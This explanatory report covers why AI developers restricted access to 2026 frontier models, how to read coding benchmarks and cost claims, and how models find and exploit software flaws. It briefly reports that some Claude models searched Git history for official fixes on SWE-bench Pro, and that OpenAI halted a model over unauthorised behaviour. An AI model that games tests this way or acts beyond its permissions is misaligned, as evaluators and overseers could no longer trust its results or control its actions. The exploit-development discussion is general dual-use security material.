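# Capability claims for frontier AI models in coding, biology and cybersecurity, and why developers delay general access

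## What does it mean to hold back a frontier model?

Holding back a frontier model means delaying or refusing its general availability after the developer has finished it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. General availability means release to any customer or member of the public who signs up, without individual vetting. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each announced frontier models that they described as far better than earlier ones at coding, biology or cybersecurity. Each company kept some of those models, or some of their abilities, from ordinary users while it worked on safeguards.

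### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Gemini 4 Argon for Google in *Gemini 4 Argon*, describing it as a frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal, said more directly that Google would withhold its most powerful model from the public for now.

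The first outside users of Gemini 4 Argon were cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026), the programme vets organisations, admits only approved teams and forbids them to resell or share access. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports the same arrangement. "Guardrail-free" is a little too strong, since Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) describes a version without *cyber* guardrails for those defenders and Google's own teams.

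Google said it needed a phased approach to release capabilities at this level safely. It was still adjusting the guardrails with feedback from early testers, and it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. Paid API customers and Google AI Ultra subscribers would get access next, then everyone else. The Indian Express quotes Google's plan to reach developers, enterprises and consumers "as soon as possible". That wording includes no date and no test that the guardrails had to pass, so Google could decide when to widen access.

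The delay ended on 13 October, 13 days after the announcement, when Kavukcuoglu declared in a second post that Argon was available to everyone. On the same day Dragan and Popa (2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Yet Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) for that date list two models. Any customer can use Gemini 4 Argon, but a second version for defensive security work, Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive, is restricted to customers on the Fairwind allowlist. Google Cloud labels both "General Availability", a term it uses for any finished, supported product, regardless of who may buy it. In the ordinary sense only the first is generally available, and Google is still holding back part of what Argon can do.

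The 13-day figure starts at the announcement, but Google had a working model before then. The Indian Express reports that the company's engineers were already using Argon for daily tasks such as debugging and moving large codebases. The model was therefore usable for more than 13 days before its general release, though how much longer can't be worked out from Google's announcement dates.

Developers may give defenders access to a model but withhold it from the public because attackers could use it too. Google said that Argon can find critical software vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real and patch them without human help. An attacker doesn't need the patch but does need the first two steps. Finding flaws is therefore a dual-use capability, meaning that it can serve both protective and harmful ends. The most valuable find for either side is a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw unknown to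 the software's makers, for which no fix exists. To use one, an attacker needs an exploit, a working method of making a system do what the attacker wants through the flaw.

Google said that Argon had found a critical flaw in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide, one that exposed sensitive personal information and that earlier frontier models had missed. Help Net Security notes that Google neither named the software nor said whether anyone had patched it, so outsiders cannot check the claim. If the claim is true, a criminal using Argon on the same software might have found the flaw too and used it to reach patients' records.

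How worrying a model's capability is depends on uplift, which is how much better someone does at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that finds a software flaw saves a skilled intruder some hours, but it makes an attack possible for a novice who could not have found the flaw alone. Developers' safety policies therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Developers usually publish their tests, along with the risks and safeguards they identified, in a report called a system card.

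A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse or unwanted behaviour of a model less likely or less harmful. Argon's safeguards include training to refuse harmful cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests, and monitors that track the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. The refusals address users who mean harm, while the monitors also cover actions no user asked for. Such behaviour is a separate reason to restrict a model, and was the reason in at least one of the other 2026 cases.

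### Four degrees of access

Argon passed through three degrees of access on its way to the public. The narrowest is internal deployment, in which only the developer's own staff and systems use the model. Before general release, Argon agents had applied memory optimisations across Google's data centres that freed more than 300 tebibytes, according to Help Net Security. Outsiders cannot misuse a model at this stage unless they steal it, but the model can still do damage inside the company or escape from a test. Some developers now restrict internal deployment too. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

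Trusted access lets people or organisations the developer has vetted use a model, often with fewer restrictions. Vetting partly replaces the safeguards, because the developer knows who is using the model and can hold them to terms. Google runs a trusted access programme called Fairwind, and OpenAI runs a similar one called Daybreak.

Argon is now generally available, with some abilities blocked. Anyone can sign up, but certain requests are refused. A defender in Fairwind can do things with Argon that the far larger public cannot. Each wider degree of release admits more users but permits fewer uses.

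OpenAI's figures of August 2026 give an idea of how much it can shrink. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes a set of sensitive requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login check, and the share that each OpenAI product completed:

| Product and access | Sensitive cyber requests completed (OpenAI's figures) |
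|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, vetted defenders (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, upper tier only (Daybreak Red) | 95% |

The increase from 1.5% to 2.0% is small because Daybreak Blue removes only the outer of two layers of protection. That layer screens cyber requests before they can do harm, often with a misuse classifier, a separate automated system that reads requests and answers and blocks or flags dangerous ones. The inner layer is the model's own trained tendency to refuse, and GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses nearly all the requests in this set. The jump to 95% comes from a different model, which OpenAI trained for security work, so it reflects both fewer refusals and greater skill. The figures also don't measure how often ordinary defensive work gets through, because OpenAI deliberately chose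 sensitive requests.

OpenAI conceded that its screening could "also block legitimate defensive work". Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Daybreak Blue solves a problem that had kept staff at Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, from using frontier models while they responded to a break-in.

The widest degree is the release of a model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that are set in training and determine its answers. Anyone can download, run and modify such an open-weight model. In the three narrower degrees, the model runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls. If someone finds a way round the safeguards, the developer can tighten a classifier, close an account or withdraw the model, though it cannot undo harm already done. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer, so a release of weights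 cannot be reversed. The owner of the copy can also train it to stop refusing requests. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports security researchers' complaint that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

### The precedent of GPT-2

In the best-known early case, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version of it. The language model could continue a short prompt with passages of plausible English, and the company feared that the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, would help people mass-produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

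When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its outside partners had still found some grounds for concern. Readers in a Cornell University survey judged the model's text fairly credible, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But two graduate students at Brown University had already trained and published a copy of similar size, so by the end the delay offered little protection.

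Sceptics still cite the GPT-2 delay. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) recalls that people now at Anthropic worried about GPT-2, "a model that in hindsight seems quaint, not dangerous". (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI in 2019 and co-authored the GPT-2 paper.) That is a fair judgement of the model but a weaker argument against the delay. There would have been little misuse to find in November 2019 if the model was harmless, but also if it was harmful and people had used the nine months to prepare for its risks. The years since, with the weights open to all, do make it more likely that the model was harmless.

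The restricted releases of 2026 differ from OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2 in how much control developers keep and in the evidence of danger. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, and it could not take back the weights it published at each stage. The developers of 2026 kept their models on controlled servers and staged access by user and type of request, so they can reverse a step that goes wrong. The fears about GPT-2 were forecasts of what people might do with fluent text, whereas OpenAI now points to particular flaws. The Vanguard USA, drawing on the trade publication CyberScoop, reports that GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and that the browser's owners have patched them. The count is OpenAI's own, but a browser maker that receives 81 bug reports can check them and dispute the count, while nobody had comparable evidence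 for checking a forecast about fake news.

### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came first. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a techtrenches.dev post hostile to Anthropic, relays Amodei's October statement on X that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". These dates come from Anthropic itself. Google's 13 days are counted from a public announcement, while Anthropic's period appears to start earlier in a model's life, so the two are not strictly comparable.

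OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). It began rolling the model out to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), promised paying ChatGPT users access over the following days. Only a small group of testers had access to the model's full cyber abilities. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour by the model. On 5 November OpenAI opened GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, with extra identity checks and monitoring.

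In the latest case, Anthropic announced several measures on 30 November, including one that holds back finished models from customers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the pause will last until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also attributes the delay to safeguards that are not yet strong enough. Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build later ones, but neither measure holds back a finished model from customers. Amodei does not regard any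 of these measures as a halt to AI development, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". The release pause does not affect models already on sale, including the updated Mythos and Fable models that Anthropic had released on 9 November.

| Model | Start of restriction | Stated reason | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
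| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | February 2026 | Advanced cyber abilities open to misuse, as The Indian Express describes the dilemma | About four months, to June, by Amodei's account |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7 August 2026, date of the public warning | Possible "critical" cyber capability | 27 days to the first rollout on 3 September; restriction on full cyber abilities had no announced end |
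| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | 28 September 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | No end date; KTVU still listed the rollout as halted on 30 November |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September 2026 | "Phased approach" while Google adjusted guardrails | 13 days, to 13 October; Cyber Permissive version still for vetted users in late October |
| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | 5 November 2026 | Specialised model for offensive security testing, with extra checks on users | No end date |
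| New Anthropic models, not named | Reported 30 November 2026 | Detection and prevention of misuse not yet good enough | No end date |

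## How much better and cheaper are new models at coding?

Coding skill is easier to measure than skill in biology or cybersecurity because a tester can run a program and see whether it works. Based on scores from 2026, models have almost certainly become much better at coding in a short time. The exact figures are less certain, and several of the best-known ones come from the companies that sell the models. Claims that a model is cheaper are harder to judge because "cheaper" and "more efficient" can each mean several things.

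### Argon's score on DeepSWE

Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that Google's main coding figure for the model was 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1. DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks from the company Datacurve. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says the tasks cover 91 active open-source projects in five programming languages. The model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own without internet access. A hand-written program for each task then tests how the new code behaves, so any working solution should pass. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the projects, so the answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

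A model's score on the public leaderboard is the share of its attempts that succeed over four runs of the whole set, with timeouts counted as failures. Argon's 77.9% corresponds to about 88 of the 113 tasks. According to DeepSWE (2026), in version 1.1 the organisers grade the agent's code in a clean environment, separate from the one where the agent worked. They also removed some flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. Pass rates and model rankings stayed close to those of the first version.

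Google DeepMind ran the test and reported the result itself, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark scores. It used mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts). The public leaderboard uses the same harness, which makes the comparison with other models fairer than most. Meta reports 79.0% for its model Muse Wonder Full, about one task more than Argon, but LLM Reference has no record of the harness Meta used.

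The gain over earlier models is clearer than the ranking of the top models. The forum post *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026) shows the leaderboard of 20 June, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 70% (±4 points), followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 67% (±6). Argon's lead over both is larger than those error ranges, but the gap between Argon and Muse Wonder is well within them.

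### Opus 5.5 and Astra on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 4.0 covers a wider range of work, with 66 complex tasks in fields that include software, machine learning, science, security and hardware. An agent must complete them by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, put each model through all 66 tasks three times. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 52.0% and Claude Opus 5 49.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 39.9%. The gain of 19.2 percentage points between the two OpenAI models is stronger evidence of progress than either company's launch table, because the same tester ran both models on the same tasks.

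Claude Opus 5.5 came out after those runs. Business Today reports that it scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, higher than Argon. That is about seven points above Astra's 59.1%, but it does not establish a lead because the two figures come from different sets of runs. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* had a different top three by late November, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. A score of 66.4% would have put Opus 5.5 second, so Artificial Analysis either measured it lower or did not rank it. The gap between first and third place is about two tasks out of 66.

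Vals AI tested both Opus 5.5 and Astra on an older version of the benchmark. In its *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), Opus 5.5 scored 87.64% and Astra 87.27%, a difference of a third of one task in a set of 89. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.77%. Astra's lead over Sol is 19 points on version 4.0 but only 1.5 points on version 2.1, because all three models solve nearly all the tasks in the older version. It is saturated, meaning that it hides differences a harder test would show. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models.

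### METR's time horizons

A model's percentage score on a test depends on how hard the test is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures difficulty by how long tasks take people. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, or estimate how long they would need. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the success rate on this curve is 50%.

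METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. The January figures implied that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its statistical model, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK government's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80% horizon. Over a year, doubling every 89 days produces a 17-fold increase, while doubling every 4.2 months produces about a 7-fold increase.

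Models have reached the limit of what METR's method can reliably measure. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks take a person that long, so estimates in that range depend on a handful of results. METR's data cannot show whether progress after Mythos Preview stayed on trend, sped up or slowed down.

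A 16-hour horizon means that the model completes half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, not that it works for 16 hours. METR's tasks don't represent all of a programmer's work, since most have goals clear enough for a computer to check.

### Faulty and leaked problems

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects, was for a long time the standard coding test. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. A model that scores above 84% must therefore have passed some of the faulty tests, by luck or because it remembered the expected answer.

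Models may have remembered some answers, because the audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests make a model's score too low and leaked answers make it too high, and nobody can tell from the total how far the two errors cancel out. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI also audited in 2026, can leak answers in another way. Programmers store a project's past versions in Git, and a careless copy of the project can include the official fix in that history. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a conference talk in which Shi reported that Claude Opus 4.6 looked for the fix in 25% of trials and Opus 4.7 in 18%, against about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT models. These figures are for attempts, and the talk gave neither the number that succeeded nor the exact number of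 trials. Finding the fix this way does not demonstrate programming skill. Shi said that DeepSWE v1.1 includes safeguards against the practice.

### The effect of the harness

The clearest case of a harness changing a result comes from outside coding. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" the test with 99.9%. On the day Astra launched, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long task.

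Both numbers are correct. The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare models because every developer's model gets the same harness. The 99.9% figure better shows what someone can achieve with Astra and the right software. The higher figure matters more in deciding whether to hold a model back, because a determined attacker will not choose the weaker harness.

Coding scores vary in the same way, though by less. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) compares OpenAI's figures for Claude models with Anthropic's. Claude Mythos 5 scores 84.3% in OpenAI's figures and 88.0% in Anthropic's, while Claude Opus 4.8 scores 78.9% and 82.7%, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 88.8%, which puts it 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 using OpenAI's figure for Mythos 5, but only 0.8 points ahead using Anthropic's.

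Testers sometimes change the harness and the tasks together. The Code carries a post in which Artificial Analysis says that it switched from Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent when it adopted Terminal-Bench 4.0. The makers of Terminal-Bench had meanwhile published results on version 3.0, a set of 74 tasks, with each model in a commercial coding tool such as OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol has a score in every one of these arrangements:

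| Terminal-Bench version | Tester and harness | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | OpenAI, several agents at once ("Ultra" mode) | 91.9% |
| 2.1 | OpenAI, ordinary mode | 88.8% |
| 2.1 | Vals AI, Terminus 2 | 85.8% |
| 3.0 | Terminal-Bench, Codex | 34.4% |
| 4.0 | Artificial Analysis, mini-SWE-agent | 39.9% |

The choice of tasks changes the score by about 50 points here, and the harness changes it by a few. So a claim such as "scores 89% on Terminal-Bench" means very little without the version number.

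### Which tests developers choose to publish

Developers decide which results go into an announcement, and Google was fairly open about where Gemini 4 Argon trailed. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reports that Argon beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on two of four coding benchmarks in Google's own table. Business Today names two tests on which Argon trailed, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierSWE v2. Some coverage did not reflect those losses. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* describes Argon as "consistently leading" in agentic coding, among other areas.

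A company can also choose tests on which every good model looks impressive. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists results for SWE-bench CLI, which covers changes to several files in open-source projects. Opus 5.5 scores 16.6%, Argon 16.3% and Fable 5.1 14.5%. Argon scores 77.9% on DeepSWE, although both tests involve substantial work on real projects. Either score alone could mislead a reader about how much of software engineering models can do. The scores depend on the test as much as on the model, so they are useful for comparing models on one test but nearly useless for estimating what share of a programmer's job a model can do.

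### What "more efficient" means

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text typically a few characters long. Input tokens are what the model reads, and output tokens are what it writes, including its reasoning. A company that calls its new model more efficient may mean that the price per token fell, that the model needs fewer tokens for a task, that it finishes sooner, or that each correctly completed task costs less. A model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another.

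In its announcement of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI said the model scored 2.8 points higher than Claude Fable 5 on a coding index from Artificial Analysis. By OpenAI's account, Sol also finished in under half the time and wrote fewer than half as many output tokens, at roughly two-thirds of the cost. The cost difference is smaller than the difference in output tokens because customers also pay for input, and because the two companies charge different prices. The time saved would matter most to someone waiting for an answer, while someone running thousands of jobs overnight would care most about the cost.

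Buyers usually want to know the cost per solved task, which is the expected spending for each task that the model completes correctly, failed attempts included. A simple formula gives it:

cost per solved task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ success rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and a user keeps trying until one works, the average number of attempts is 1/*p*. Dividing the cost of one attempt by the success rate therefore gives the average cost of a success, including the failed attempts.

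Suppose an attempt uses 200,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. At Argon's introductory prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the input costs $0.40 and the output $0.50, for a total of $0.90. With a success rate of 75%, a solved task costs $0.90 ÷ 0.75 = $1.20. At $4 and $20 per million tokens, the attempt costs $1.80 and the solved task $2.40. Better accuracy couldn't fully offset that increase, because a solved task would still cost $1.80 even if every attempt succeeded.

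The number of tokens a model uses can affect the cost of a task more than the price per token. Google raised Argon's output limit from 64,000 tokens to a million, and Hindustan Times quotes Kavukcuoglu telling customers that the model could produce "hundreds of thousands of tokens" in one go. If the attempt above used 500,000 output tokens instead of 50,000, it would cost $5.40 at the same prices, and the cost per solved task would be $7.20.

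The formula assumes that retries are independent, so a failure doesn't change the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Real failures tend to cluster on hard tasks. In an extreme case, a model always solves 75 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 25. A user who allows three attempts per task then spends $67.50 on the 75 solvable tasks and another $67.50 on the other 25. That is $1.80 per solved task instead of $1.20, and 25 tasks remain unsolved. DeepSWE's leaderboard data could be used to test the assumption, because it also includes how often a model solves a task at least once in four tries. If attempts were independent and each had a 75% chance of success, that share would be 99.6%. A much lower share would show that failures cluster.

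The calculation also assumes that users can recognise a failure at no cost. A program checks the code on a benchmark, but in a company a person often has to read it. If each check takes $15 of an engineer's time, the solved task in the example costs (0.90 + 15) ÷ 0.75 = $21.20. Doubling the token price would raise this by less than 6%, to $22.40. When people review every attempt, the success rate affects the cost of a solved task far more than the price of the model does.

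Actual bills are a little more complicated because developers discount input that the model has read before. The DeepSWE leaderboard lists average costs that users can put into the formula. In June, Fable 5 at its highest setting cost $21.63 per task and solved 70%, while GPT-5.5 cost $7.23 and solved 67%. That gives $30.90 per solved task for Fable 5 and $10.79 for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 was nearly three times as expensive, and its three-point lead was within the margin of error.

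### Is Opus 5.5 really 40% cheaper?

Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5, although it cut list prices by only 20%. Both figures can be right if the newer model also uses fewer tokens. If each token costs 80% as much and the total bill is 60% as large, the model must use 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 75% as many tokens, assuming the same mix of input and output. That 25% reduction is plausible, and is much smaller than the difference in output tokens that OpenAI reported between Sol and Fable 5.

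Artificial Analysis measures what models spend per task, so its figures are a natural way to check Anthropic's claim. In its *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra*, Opus 5 cost $0.43 per task at low effort, a setting that limits how much the model reasons. The price cut alone would lower this to about $0.34. If Anthropic's claim holds at that setting, Opus 5.5 should cost about $0.26 on the same tasks. The comparison predates Opus 5.5, so it provides only a baseline for testing the claim.

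A fair cost comparison would have to use the same tasks for both models. Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index and 51 on version 4.3, because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests with harder ones. Changing the tests can also change the cost per task. Until someone runs both models on the same version at the same effort setting, the 20% reflects only Anthropic's list prices, and the other half of the saving is Anthropic's own estimate.

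The same company's figures do support some other comparisons. On version 4.3 of the index, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 42, at $0.25 and $1.40 per task. Artificial Analysis counts all spending, whether or not the model succeeds, and coding makes up only a fifth of the index. But when two models have the same score, calculating the cost per successful task would change both costs by roughly the same factor, so the ratios should hold. The more expensive model cost more than twice as much in the first pair and more than five times as much in the second, much larger differences than the 40% Anthropic advertises between its own models.

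### Do programmers finish more work?

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on the earnings call for the third quarter of 2026 that Argon led to 35% more code from the company's own engineers. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, relying on a report in Digit, says that teams across Chrome, Ads and Search used Argon to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. The article doesn't describe the method behind either figure.

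An interview with Pichai suggests that the method may have been a before-and-after comparison, with no group of engineers who went without Argon. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports him saying that in the four weeks after Argon's launch, Google saw 30% more changelists (its term for code submissions) and a third fewer rollbacks (submissions that engineers later reverse). Mint points out that these figures don't isolate the effect of AI or show that the gains will last. Engineers can also raise the number of submissions by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The fall in rollbacks is more encouraging, since careless use of AI would probably increase them, but four weeks is a short time for mistakes to come to light.

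Pichai had previously used a different measure, the share of Google's new code that is generated by AI. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported in April that this share had risen to 75%, from 25% in 2024. He has since said that the percentage is no longer a meaningful measure, and he is right, because it doesn't show whether anyone got more done.

Google can run a better test. Head Topics' *Google、自社LLMでAIコード作成比率75%超えの開発効率革命* describes a trial in which 29,000 Google developers used either Gemini 2.5 Pro or a model Google had trained on its internal code, without knowing which. Those with the custom model needed 23.1% fewer exchanges with the AI to finish a task, and the share of AI-written lines that survived unchanged after 14 days was 16.8% higher. The trial did not involve Argon and compared one AI model with another, so it cannot confirm the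 35%, but a similar blind trial would make that claim more convincing.

Studies outside Google also find large increases in the amount of code. A July 2026 study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that pull requests, which are proposed changes submitted for others to review and accept, rose to 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

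In the same terms, activity rose to as much as 2.8 times its former level, pull requests to about 2.1 times and releases to 1.3 times. The two studies covered different developers, so comparisons between them are only suggestive, but the gap between activity and releases within the second study is large. Writing code is one part of producing software. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the changes, fit them together and find users. As with the $15 check in the earlier example, once code is cheap, most of the cost lies in this other work.

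These findings are consistent with the benchmarks. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench measure whether a model can complete a defined task, and models complete many more of them than they did a year ago. The studies measure how much of that ability reaches customers, which so far is a modest share. That is a reason to doubt predictions of a sudden boom in software, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because an intruder who wants one working exploit doesn't need to pass code review or find customers.

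## How well can new models find and exploit software flaws?

Finding a flaw in a program is usually easier than building an exploit for it, for both people and models. The frontier models of early 2026 found many flaws but could rarely exploit them. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, could do both. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, announced in November, appears to be stronger. Most of the evidence comes from the two companies, but academics built some of the tests and a browser maker has confirmed some of the flaws.

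### From a flaw to a working exploit

Finding a flaw means noticing that code can misbehave, for instance by writing outside the memory it has reserved. A proof of concept shows that the flaw is real by giving the program an input that makes it misbehave on demand. An exploit goes further, for example by running the attacker's own commands. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that a proof of concept only indicates that a bug is reproducible or reachable, not that anyone could do harm with it.

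Much of the work is in turning a proven flaw into an exploit, because the makers of operating systems and browsers expect to miss some flaws and add further defences. The Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, sits at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can alter memory doesn't know what is where. A browser runs a web page's code in a sandbox, which keeps it away from the rest of the computer. An attacker may therefore need several flaws and a program that uses them in the right order.

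A simple count of the flaws a model finds does not show how serious each one is. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe two old flaws that Mythos Preview found, each of which counts as one vulnerability. The first is a 16-year-old mistake in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. A specially made video can crash the program, but they believe it would be hard to do anything worse with it. The second is a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The model found it and built an exploit that gives a stranger on the internet complete control of a server running a file-sharing service. It did this within hours and without human help after the first instruction.

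The access an attacker needs at the start also matters. The FreeBSD exploit works remotely, while a local privilege escalation requires an attacker who can already run programs on the machine as an ordinary user, and makes them root, the user with full control. Mythos Preview found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it failed to exploit any of them in several thousand scans, and all its successful Linux exploits were local.

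Claims about memory bugs are easier to check than claims about logic flaws. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects illegal memory access automatically, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, confirmed all 112 bugs that Anthropic had reported with the help of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. No such tool exists for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, because the program does nothing visibly illegal. Anthropic says it found many of these too, but that it cannot validate them nearly as well.

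### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

The best-known result comes from Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code of web pages, and Mozilla had patched them in the next version. Anthropic then asked its models to turn these flaws into exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, and in 29 more attempts it gained control of the processor's registers without completing an exploit.

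The 181 are successful attempts rather than separate flaws in Firefox. Carlini and colleagues add in a footnote that the target was a test program imitating part of Firefox, without the browser's sandbox or other extra defences. The test is good evidence that Mythos Preview is far better than Opus 4.6 at this step, but an attacker would still have to escape the sandbox. Anthropic says its researchers, working with the model, also escaped the sandbox of a real browser and produced a web page that could write to the kernel of a visitor's operating system. It withheld the details because the flaws had not yet been fixed.

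A broader test covered about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a collection that testers already check with random input. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash on a five-tier scale. Tier 1 is a basic crash, and tier 5 lets the attacker control what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, all on fully patched software.

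At the bottom of the scale, the new model did a little more than twice as well as the old ones. At the top, where the old models never succeeded, it succeeded ten times in 7,000 runs. That rate is low, but an attacker can run the model on everything and keep only the successes.

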